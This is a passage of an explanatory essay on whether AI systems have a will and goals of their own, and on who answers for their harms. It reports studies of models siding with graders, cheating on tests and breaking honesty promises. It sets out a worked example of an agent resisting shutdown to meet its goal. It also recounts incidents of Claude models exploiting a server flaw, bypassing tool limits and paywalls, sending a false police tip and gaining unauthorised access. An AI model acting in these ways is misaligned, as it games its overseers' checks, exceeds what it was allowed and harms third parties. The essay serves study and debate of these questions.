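Defining agency precisely also makes it possible to prove that some systems lack it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) requires an agent to build a model of its surroundings, use the model to compare the consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the best one. Building the model involves copying information from the surroundings, and comparing actions requires a fresh copy of the model for each action considered.

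Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. The simplest quantum system can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩ or in a combination, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1 on measurement. Suppose a machine correctly copies the two basic states, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, meaning that what they do to a combination is the same combination of what they do to its parts. So the machine produces

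α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

whereas two real copies would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are the same only if α or β is zero. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, measurements of the machine's two outputs always agree, while measurements of two real copies would disagree half the time.

Imperfect copying helps little. With the best method, each of two copies matches the original with a score of 5/6, and the score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. A random guess averages 1/2. Even a system that found unlimited copies in its surroundings would fail the third condition because, due to linearity, no single operation can always detect which of two tested actions did better and then perform only that one.

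The result does not apply to brains or ordinary computers, because contact with their surroundings keeps them in states of a known kind, which they can copy freely. It is a problem for theories that place deliberation in delicate quantum states of the brain. The result also depends on a demanding definition that requires comparing the consequences of actions, which a bacterium probably doesn't do. Adlam and colleagues accept that biologists may need a looser one. But within its limits, this is a real impossibility proof, of the kind that Rapaport looked for and did not find in Landgrebe and Smith's book.

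### What these models leave out

Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics cannot model the will, because a person is too complex a system. Cohen and Levesque and Ward and colleagues have defined mathematically what it is to keep a goal, or to bring about one result on purpose and another as a side effect, and programs can meet these definitions. This would refute Landgrebe and Smith if they meant that nobody can describe intending mathematically. But they can reply that the definitions don't predict whether a particular technician will keep to the plan for Friday. They may be right about that, but as Simon pointed out, an artificial mind need not match any actual person. To rule out a machine that intends, they would have to show that the definitions leave out something essential to intending.

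Felt value is one candidate. In the server example, the lower bill is worth 10 by stipulation. The calculation would be the same whether the bill mattered to the agent or the agent only had a 10 in its memory, but Scheler thought that only the first agent could have a purpose. Adding a number to represent feeling would not help, because any state with the same effect on the agent's choices could replace it.

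The definitions also do not mention consciousness. Cohen and Levesque represent a belief by the set of situations consistent with it, in the same way for a person and a program. If Searle is right that only a being capable of consciousness can intend anything, Cohen and Levesque's conditions may all be necessary but are not sufficient.

Cohen and Levesque's logic only partly covers the ownership of goals. It can express that the server agent will pursue a lower bill only while it believes that the manager wants one. This shows what would make the agent drop the goal, but not whether the goal has become its own.

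## Where an AI system's goals come from and whether they are its own

The manager's sentence about the computing bill is the last of several influences on what the server agent pursues. The agent's model has already learned from human writing, from examples of how an assistant should behave, and from scores on practice tasks. Each of these can leave it with tendencies the manager never asked for.

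### From imitating people to following an instruction

Developers start with pretraining, which teaches the model to continue human writing. People wrote much of that text to achieve a goal. To continue a ransom note or a sales pitch well, a model has to capture how someone seeking a ransom or a sale would write. Pretraining therefore leaves a model able to write in pursuit of almost any goal, without committing it to a particular one.

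Developers then train the model towards a chosen character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. They give it example conversations, and people or other models judge which of its answers fit the character better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built realistic training situations around traits such as truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction. They wanted to know whether good behaviour in fields such as health and education would carry over to situations not covered in training.

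Reinforcement learning made long tasks possible. In 2023, the programs BabyAGI and AutoGPT ran the language model GPT-4 in a loop. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), GPT-4 wrote sensible to-do lists but struggled to stay focused, and one reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing its first task instead of starting the second. Reliable agents appeared in the second half of 2024, as companies changed how they trained models. In the newer training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually an automatic one) scores the attempts, and a program makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found that this training amplifies behaviours the model learned in pretraining. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes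 a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a tendency that is common at the start has an advantage.

The last source of an AI system's goals is the user's instruction. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) applies List and Pettit's definition of an agent to language models and locates a model's "motivational state" partly in the prompt and partly in the training that follows pretraining. This fits the server agent, whose manager asked for a lower bill in the prompt but did not say whether to ask before switching things off. The agent's readiness to go ahead may have come from training tasks in which there was nobody to ask.

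### Keys the agents could not use

Choosing a reward does not determine which goal a system learns. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training agents on a maze game in which opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so an agent that went after every key did very well. When the researchers then put the agents into mazes with more keys than chests, the agents went on collecting keys they could never use. Some got stuck trying to reach the keys they already had, which were displayed at the edge of the maze.

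Pursuing keys to open chests and pursuing keys for their own sake had earned almost the same reward in training, so nothing had favoured the goal the designers intended. Researchers still cannot reliably predict such results. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, because there was no good theory of how an agent's training history affects its behaviour in a new environment.

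No person wanted the agents to hoard keys, which counts against the claim that a machine's goals are always someone else's. But a goal doesn't become the system's own just because nobody else wanted it. Nobody plans a person's hiccups, and the person isn't trying to hiccup either. The goal could still be the agents' own even though they first pursued keys as a means. John Stuart Mill observed that people often come to want money for itself after wanting it for what it buys, and a miser's love of money is surely the miser's own.

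### Whether a model's preferences fit together

If training gives a model lasting preferences, they should at least be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers, and presented the outcomes in both orders. Then they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles. For the largest models, the share was below 1%.

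Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome a utility, a number that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and fitted the utilities to the answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance around that average, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If the parrot's average is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models' choices better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that some of these are disturbing, such as those that place AIs above humans.

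Their method of averaging answers can hide how much those answers depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 95% of the time when it is option A but 35% of the time when it is option B. The average is 65%, which looks like a mild preference for the parrot, although the option's position affected the choice more than its content did. Averaging is a reasonable way to look for a preference in noisy answers, and people's answers also depend on wording. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' answers about cultural values were very unstable when the format of the question changed. A forced choice also prevents a model from answering that it doesn't care.

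A model's answers could be perfectly stable without reflecting goals of its own. A model that always picked whatever most readers would consider better news would have very few cycles in its preferences, because it would be using a single scale. But that scale might only summarize other people's preferences and have no influence on what the model does as an agent. Choices that use up time or money would be better evidence than answering "A", which requires the model to give up nothing. Similarly, spending time practicing the piano is better evidence that someone wants to learn it than saying so.

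### How hard a model tries

Tom Everitt and colleagues looked at what models do with a goal once they have it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), they define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. Poor results alone don't show that a model isn't trying, since the task may be too hard for it. So the researchers first measured how well a model did on the separate parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan, and worked out how well it should do on the whole. In simplified form:

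goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score its abilities allow − random score)

Suppose that random choices would save the company £100 a month, that the server agent is capable of saving £900, and that it actually saves £600. Its goal-directedness is then 500/800, or about 63%. It may have stopped after finding the idle servers, although it can compare the prices of hosting contracts when asked. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed, and that encouraging them in the prompt helped only moderately. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so these results are probably out of date.

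*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of this kind with probes, which are simple programs designed to read information about the goal from a model's internal activity. The agent performed well when the researchers changed its environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach one goal by way of another. But irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour.

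In both studies, researchers assigned the goals. A model that makes little effort might have another aim, or might just be easily distracted. Testing for another aim requires a guess about what that aim is.

### Siding with the grader

One goal a model might have is to win the approval of whatever scores its work. This is normally hard to detect, because such a model behaves the same as one that does what users want, as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believe.

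Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fictitious documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in code and users prefer another, and in the other version the preferences are swapped. The documents describe users' preferences as well as the grader's because a model might otherwise infer that they are the same. They never describe how AI models respond to those preferences. If the model's code follows the grader's supposed preference in both versions, its beliefs about the grader are affecting what it does. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and in a test on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

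They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's model o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. In another test, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to finish a task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, or the reverse.

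| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column compares the odds of breaking the promise. For the late checkpoint, the odds are 87 to 13 in one condition and 9 to 91 in the other.

The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets mention honesty so often. The late checkpoint kept breaking them at close to its original rate when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. The trend varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, the result is better evidence of a goal than answers to a questionnaire. The experiment resembles telling the server agent that the company has already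 paid for its servers, because the researchers changed a belief about what the action would achieve and the action changed with it.

Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests, and it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in November 2026 that recent models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because cheating raises their score.

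None of this settles whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research uses the word "motivation" even more cautiously, for any pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a certain result, such as a tendency to close every bracket in code. Used this way, the word describes a system's behaviour without implying that anything inside it resembles a desire.

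### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

Darwin noticed that breeders who select animals for one feature usually change others by accident. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same mathematics applies to reinforcement learning. For a trait that one can see in a model's answers, the change in one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, and s is how strongly a particular answer shows it. ω is the probability of that answer after the training step divided by its probability before. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a trait spreads if training tends to make the answers that show it more likely, whatever the reason. Biologists call this the Price equation. Its full form has a second term, which is zero here because the step doesn't change how strongly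 a given answer shows the trait.

Suppose a model cannot do arithmetic and follows the user's hint on 30% of multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The hints are right half the time, and its other guesses are right a quarter of the time. If a training step makes correct answers 20% more likely relative to wrong ones, hint-following rises from 30% to 31%. If the model never learns any arithmetic, hint-following reaches about 98% after 100 such steps, even though the training rewarded correct answers, not agreement with the user.

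Soubki and colleagues saw something similar in a small real model. They trained it for 100 steps on arithmetic questions with hints and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint.

One can calculate ω only after the step has happened, so the equation can trace a change to its source but cannot predict which traits will go along with success. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to identify the pressures behind such changes. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as finding out what earns reward. If 1,000 rounds of training all use one kind of task, a trick that works only there can earn reward in all 1,000. If the rounds are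 split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn reward in only ten, while the general strategy can still do so in every round. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was rare at first.

Models in tests have also acted to preserve their existing values. This might suggest that the values are the models' own, but it doesn't prove it, because an addict who hates wanting a drug can still go to great lengths to protect a supply of it.

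### Frankfurt's addicts

In his 1971 account of the will, Harry Frankfurt imagines two people with the same irresistible craving for a drug. One hates the craving, struggles against it and wants to act on the desire to stay clean instead, but the craving is too strong. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded.

Frankfurt calls wanting a drug a first-order desire and wanting to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. He cares most about second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving to understand it, but not want it to lead to taking the drug. That doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act, which is a narrower meaning than Scheler's.

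The unwilling addict takes the drug because of a desire that is in one sense alien, since the addict doesn't want to act on it. The willing addict's desire is just as strong and just as chemical in origin, but it is the addict's own. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has desires and may be very good at satisfying them, but doesn't care which of them lead to action. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that someone is a person because they have second-order volitions, meaning that they want certain desires to be the ones they act on.

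Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. The addict can be at odds with the wish to be rid of the craving, just as with the craving itself, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem. Frankfurt later answered that the series stops when someone backs a desire wholeheartedly, with no unresolved conflict about it. This plausibly describes making up one's mind, but a person might lack conflict only because somebody has removed every thought that could cause it. Frankfurt accepted this consequence and held that how people came to identify with a desire doesn't matter. On his account, Mele's Ernie owns his goals if he stands behind them, even though a goddess also arranged for him to do so.

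### Giving a model reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight for now, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. Anthropic says it hopes Claude will recognise the values as its own.

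Suppose the server agent runs on a model with this training. It tends to finish tasks quickly, and it also tends to check with people before doing something they might regret. If it simply acts on whichever tendency is stronger, it is like Frankfurt's wanton, however cleverly it plans. To have a second-order volition, it would need a further state that favours checking over speed and affects what it does when the two conflict. Reasons could help with this in a way that a bare rule could not, because a model that connects the rule about checking with the harm it prevents can apply it to a case that nobody listed, such as a server that only the accounts department uses.

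It is easy to get a model to state that it endorses its values, but the statement is weak evidence that the model identifies with them. A model that seeks its grader's approval would produce the same statement if it predicted that the grader would like it. Anthropic trained Claude on Claude's constitution, and acknowledges that Claude's agreement with it is therefore not strong evidence that the constitution is right.

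Højmark and colleagues' method suggests one way to separate these possibilities. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents about graders, with the first copy's documents saying that graders reward models for standing by their values and the second's saying that graders reward models for dropping them. If the endorsement disappeared in the second copy, it was a way to please the grader. Another test would be to give a model the means to weaken a tendency it disapproves of, as the unwilling addict may hand the drugs to a friend. A model that criticises its own flattery could ask another program to check its drafts, even if this slowed its work. If it never does so, the criticism probably doesn't reflect real disapproval.

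Claude is supposed to prioritize human oversight and let people correct it even when it disagrees, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it has no goals of its own. Someone who gives a friend the car keys before a party still has their own goals, and has thought about when not to trust those goals. It is harder to call the goals the person's own if the person had no say in the arrangement, which is closer to Claude's position. Children have no say in their upbringing either, but nobody can retrain them overnight if they later reject it.

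Dai doubts that any of this could make an AI system an agent in the fuller sense. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, Dai distinguishes "mechanistic" agency, the ability to act on information, from "volitional" agency, the ability to make decisions according to one's own desires. Dai argues that AI systems lack the second kind and that we should instead view them as the outcome of political processes among people. People did write the constitution and decide whose advice to take on it, but Ernie's case suggests that we cannot conclude from that alone that the resulting values belong only to them. Scheler raises a stronger objection, that a desire requires something to matter to the one who has it, and adding more levels of desire does not meet that requirement.

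### Whether the model is only playing a character

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrated this with a guessing game in which a user asks a language model to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because no object was fixed at the start. Shanahan and colleagues suggested that the model similarly doesn't commit to a single character, but keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

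According to this view, a model that says it loves honesty is no more honest than an actor playing Hamlet is set on revenge. Later experiments give the idea some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from 2025 in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes, and it began to behave immorally in general. It recommended expired medicines to a bored user and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Another model, trained to use nineteenth-century names for birds, began to express nineteenth-century views about women. A natural explanation is that the training changed what sort of person the model was imitating.

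The comparison with actors is misleading in one respect. An actor has goals apart from the part, but nobody has found a second set of goals behind the assistant character that would make the first set a pretence. The effects of the character's actions are also real, since the eleven servers did shut down.

Playing a part can also turn into having a character. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, and a new teacher who starts by acting strict may, ten years later, be strict everywhere, even when nobody is watching. A model's character would likewise have to guide it in every situation, whether or not it is observed. A little training on insecure code was enough to replace one character with another in some models, which suggests that those models would not have met this standard.

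### The weights, the character or the run

Saying that a goal is the system's own also requires deciding what the system is, and there are at least three candidates. The weights are the file of numbers that training produces. The character is the pattern of behaviour that people recognise as Claude, for example. A run is one stretch of activity, such as the server agent's work from the manager's instruction to the final output, including its records.

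If a manager asks an AI system to help lower a bill, the model's weights are a poor candidate for the owner of that goal. They were the same before the manager typed anything, and they may be in use at the same moment to help a hosting company raise its prices. One person can have conflicting aims, but not thousands of unrelated ones that never interact. The weights also don't pursue anything when nobody is running them, although lasting tendencies such as flattery do depend on them.

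The character lasts longer than any run and may survive a change of weights, as when a company releases a new version under the same name. But it can be hard to say how many characters a model has. Astral Codex Ten also describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. This version cheated on tasks that looked graded. Otherwise it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that a grader would score it and making the grader clearly visible.

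One could describe this as a single character that gives up its scruples for a high score, or as two characters that use the same weights. Frankfurt's question of which desire the system sides with has no stable answer here, because the answer depends on whether the system sees a grader. People also change with their surroundings, but someone who would join a terrorist plot for a good mark has little commitment to opposing terrorism.

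The run is the best candidate for what has the goal of a lower bill. It contains the instruction, the plan and the record of what the agent has done so far. It also uses the weights, so any tendency they produce to favour some goals over others can affect what happens in the run. This matters because, on Frankfurt's account, the same thing has to have both the desire and the attitude towards it. A human being normally has one brain, one character and one life, so philosophers could discuss whether a desire is someone's own without first asking who or what has it.

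But a run may last only a few minutes. The system starts with values fixed by training and a task chosen by somebody else, and it has little chance to revise either before the run ends. Ernie, by contrast, had thirty years to work on his character. David Chalmers has suggested that when we talk to a chatbot, we may be talking to a thread, a series of computations connected by memory. An agent that kept its records for a year and changed its priorities after noticing which aims had turned out badly would have a better claim to its goals than one that starts afresh with each instruction.

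## Whether a system without a will can still be dangerous, and who answers for it

Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. They give two reasons not to fear that machines will take over. The first is that anything that seeks power must have a will, and they think no machine has one. The second is that machines will never be intelligent enough. These reasons are independent, since a machine might be very capable without having a will, and chimpanzees, which Landgrebe and Smith say have a will, have not taken over.

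### Whether seeking power requires a will

Simon objected that a computer doesn't have to cope perfectly with the world to be dangerous. It might be unable to model complex systems and still do better than people at the tasks that bring power, just as people do better at them than chimpanzees. Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that seeking power requires a will, and that Simon had not understood this. But in the same reply they accepted that computers can outperform people at many tasks.

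That concession weakens their case. People gain power by raising money, winning allies and learning their rivals' secrets, and someone could order a machine to help with all of this. Landgrebe and Smith say any will at work in a machine is human, and some humans want to be dictators. The machine's lack of a will would not prevent a takeover of this kind.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they meant machines taking over on their own account. Much then depends on what "seeking power" means. If it means wanting power, it may well require a will, but then it follows only that machines will never want to rule. If it means acting in ways that increase one's control, a will seems unnecessary. A strangler fig, which presumably has no will, grows around a tree, takes its light and eventually stands in its place.

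But a fig is alive, and natural selection has shaped it to spread. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody knows how to engineer a drive to survive. Without such a drive, it is not obvious why a machine would try to gain control of anything, or even to stay switched on.

### Why many goals make power useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system may try to keep running and to gain money and computing power, even if nobody gave it a drive to survive, because these things usually help it achieve whatever goal it has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Fourie defines such "instrumental goals" as goals that nobody programmed but that help a system reach the ones people did program. Omohundro argued, for example, that unless its designers take special care, a robot that only plays chess will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't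 win games while it is off.

Suppose the server agent saves the company £300 a month, and its goal is to have saved as much as possible by the end of the year. The manager plans to switch it off after two months. If the agent allows this, it will have saved £600. If it can stop the manager at a cost of £50 in extra computing, it will have saved

12 × £300 − £50 = £3,550

so it does better by stopping the manager. Nothing in this calculation gives any value to the agent's survival. Now suppose that its goal is for the company to save as much as possible, whoever does the saving, and that the manager has found a replacement that saves £400 a month. If the agent lets the manager switch it off, the company will save

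2 × £300 + 10 × £400 = £4,600

so this agent has no reason to resist.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about such choices in 2021. In a simple case, switching a system off leads to one final situation, while leaving it on keeps three others within reach. If a goal is a random ranking of the four situations, each situation is equally likely to rank first, so staying on is the better choice for three goals out of four. If staying on kept 99 situations within reach, it would be better for 99 goals out of 100. But developers do not choose goals at random, and the proof applies to systems that always make the best choice, which no real system does.

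The argument assumes that a system selects actions by their likely effects, and that its goal extends far enough into the future for control to matter. An agent whose goal concerned only today's invoice would gain nothing by preventing a shutdown next month. The argument also assumes that the system has learned that staying on or having resources would help, and that nothing else in its training outweighs this. None of these assumptions requires consciousness, felt values or setting oneself to do something, because the system only has to pursue a goal effectively. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives", but he didn't mean anything like Scheler's vital impulse.

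Landgrebe and Smith can reply that no machine could pursue a goal effectively enough in the open world to take it over. But this repeats their argument about intelligence, which would apply equally if machines had wills. Their claim that machines have no will therefore adds little to their reassurance, which depends on how capable machines can become.

The instrumental argument does not show that today's systems are trying to gain power either. Liu and Gabriel's agents often failed to do tasks they had heard about on an earlier day. A system that forgets so much could do sudden damage, but it would have trouble sustaining a long campaign to seize control. That danger depends partly on how long a system keeps its goals, which researchers can measure without deciding whether it has a will.

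### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish its calculations. Other models reached public data without paying the fee, or got around a limit Anthropic had put on one of their tools. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

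Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is what one would expect from the instrumental argument, on a small scale. The people who set the task had not asked for access to a server, but access helped to complete it.

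Other cases look more like mistakes. Testers asked one model to fill in a form and stop before the final step, but it sent the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It filled in a form and sent a tip claiming that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, Claude may have meant to fill in the form without meaning to mislead the police, like the man who saws a plank without knowing that it is Smith's.

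Landgrebe and Smith can call all of these cases malfunctions, as they could Mythos 5's cover-up. That description explains why nobody wanted the result and directs attention to the people who can repair the system. It also fits the case of the model that misjudged the confirmation page.

Malfunction explains the workarounds less well. If we expect Claude to keep pursuing a task, we can predict that it will look for another route when one is blocked, which we could not predict from knowing only that machines sometimes go wrong. Several different models also got around the same kind of limit on their tools, and unrelated faults are unlikely to have produced the same useful result. Landgrebe and Smith could say that Anthropic's training gave all these models the same bad habit. But a general habit of finding ways around obstacles is much of what the instrumental argument requires, even if we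 call it a malfunction.

These incidents are far less serious than a takeover. None of the four kinds of behaviour Anthropic lists involves stockpiling resources or resisting shutdown. The incidents are evidence that systems find methods nobody asked for, but only weak evidence that those methods would include seeking lasting control.

### Fjelland on losing control without a takeover

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, Fjelland (2024) accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines cannot have general intelligence, but not their conclusion that there is nothing to fear. Fjelland doubts that ruling the world requires much intelligence. People may hand over control without any machine trying to take it.

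In 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty sailed from Bermuda to Boston, relying on satellite navigation. About an hour into the voyage, a fault in the antenna made the readings wrong. An officer on duty did not see a buoy that the ship should have passed, but he trusted the equipment so much that he did not report this. The ship was off course for about thirty hours and ran aground on a sandbank. Fjelland thinks that people who rely on machines to read, write and navigate for them gradually lose the ability to do these things well, and may not notice the loss.

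Fjelland also worries about technological determinism, the belief that inventions could not have turned out differently. Developers who believe this may stop asking whether they should build something. Landgrebe and Smith's book has only about half a page on how AI will change the world, most of it about jobs. Fjelland recommends removing that page and the subtitle, and changing the title.

Fjelland does not mean "rule" literally, so this does not refute the claim that machines will never take over. The crew of the Royal Majesty could have changed course at any time, and nothing in the navigation system would have stopped them. But the two dangers can make each other worse. If a system tends to work around restrictions, people need the skill and attention to notice. Fortunately, the site had marked Claude's false tip as spam, but Philadelphia police learned of it only when Anthropic told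 them more than two months later.

### Harms that nobody could predict

The officer on the ship could have reported the missing buoy, so it seems fair to blame him. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave us with nobody to blame, which he called a responsibility gap. We normally hold people morally responsible for what a machine does only if they could have known roughly what it would do and had some control over it. A machine that keeps learning may eventually behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could have predicted. Blaming them would then be unfair, and we don't know how to blame the machine.

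The argument assumes only that people cannot predict or control the machine well enough, not that it has a will. It is less convincing when people could foresee the kind of harm, if not the details. Nobody could have predicted that Claude would report a sighting near a particular street in Philadelphia. But Claude was instructed to carry out invented tasks on live web pages, and it was forbidden to log in or share personal information but not to send forms. People could have foreseen that a made-up message might reach someone who would take it seriously.

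Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Even if Claude had a will, its false belief would be at least a partial excuse, as it would be for a person who thought they were in an exercise. The obvious human failure was the misconfiguration, and people can be responsible for that without intending harm.

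The case also shows how difficult control can be. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of Claude's activity but missed another set that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million, and used Claude to review those, which were more than any human staff could read. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still miss something, so Matthias's gap could be real in some cases.

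Under strict liability, a producer may have to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the producer was not careless. This is partly because producers profit from their products and can insure against the risk. A 2024 European Union directive applies this approach to software, including AI. Strict liability can compensate victims when nobody is to blame, and courts can apply it without a theory of the will. But it does not identify a culprit, which some victims may also want.

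### Fourie's proposal for legal agency

Fourie suggests that the law might sometimes need to treat an AI system itself as a legal agent, which is different from treating it as a moral agent. Following Kant, Fourie says that morality concerns a person's inner reasons for acting, whereas law concerns how people's choices affect one another. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights or duties. Legal agency is the further ability to create, change or end them by acting, whether intentionally or not. A newborn has legal personhood but almost no legal agency, while a company has both.

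An AI system could therefore have legal agency even if it had no will. Fourie is thinking of cases where a capable system does something persistent and hard to detect that nobody can adequately attribute to a human decision. In those cases, legal agency would add a layer of accountability without replacing the responsibility of developers, owners and users. Fourie admits it is still unclear how to hold such an agent to account.

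It is also unclear what this layer would add. Suppose the server agent signs a year's contract with a hosting company. A model law that most American states have adopted already allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even when no person reviews what they do. The contract binds the people or companies that use the program, so the program's actions can have legal effects even though it has no rights or duties.

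Making the program liable would create other problems. It would have only the money someone gave it, and a company might give it very little and send victims to it for compensation. The law would also have to decide what the agent is. The run in which Claude sent the false tip had presumably ended long before anyone noticed, and punishing the model's weights would affect thousands of unrelated users. A compulsory insurance fund could pay victims without these difficulties. This doesn't show that legal agency for AI is impossible, but Fourie needs a case that ordinary liability and insurance could not handle.

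### The Catholic position

*Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 document from two Vatican departments, says that only the human being, not the machine, is truly a moral agent. It also acknowledges that systems able to learn make it harder to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. It treats this as a reason to identify the responsible people more carefully, whereas Matthias thought that in some cases nobody might be responsible.

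In an October speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) likewise called machines tools and not persons. He argued that AI systems have no body or experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility is. He warned that granting them legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity" (translation from Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*).

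These are separate arguments. The first is about what machines are, and by itself it does not rule out legal personality, because companies have legal personality and don't feel joy or pain either. The second is about how people might use the law. It would be a good reason for caution even if a machine had a will, because the maker could still use the machine's legal personality to avoid paying. So someone can disagree with the Pope about machine minds and still agree with him about legal personality.

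Leo XIV's speech also shows that people can deny machines a will and still fear them. He thinks decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under informed human control, and he wants states to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He agrees with much of Landgrebe and Smith's view of machines but is less confident than they are.

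### What would change if Claude had a will

Even if Claude had a will, Anthropic would still have to answer for connecting it to the internet and for what Claude did there. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even though employees have wills. Claude would also still need testing, monitoring and a way to stop it, since we supervise people in dangerous jobs too.

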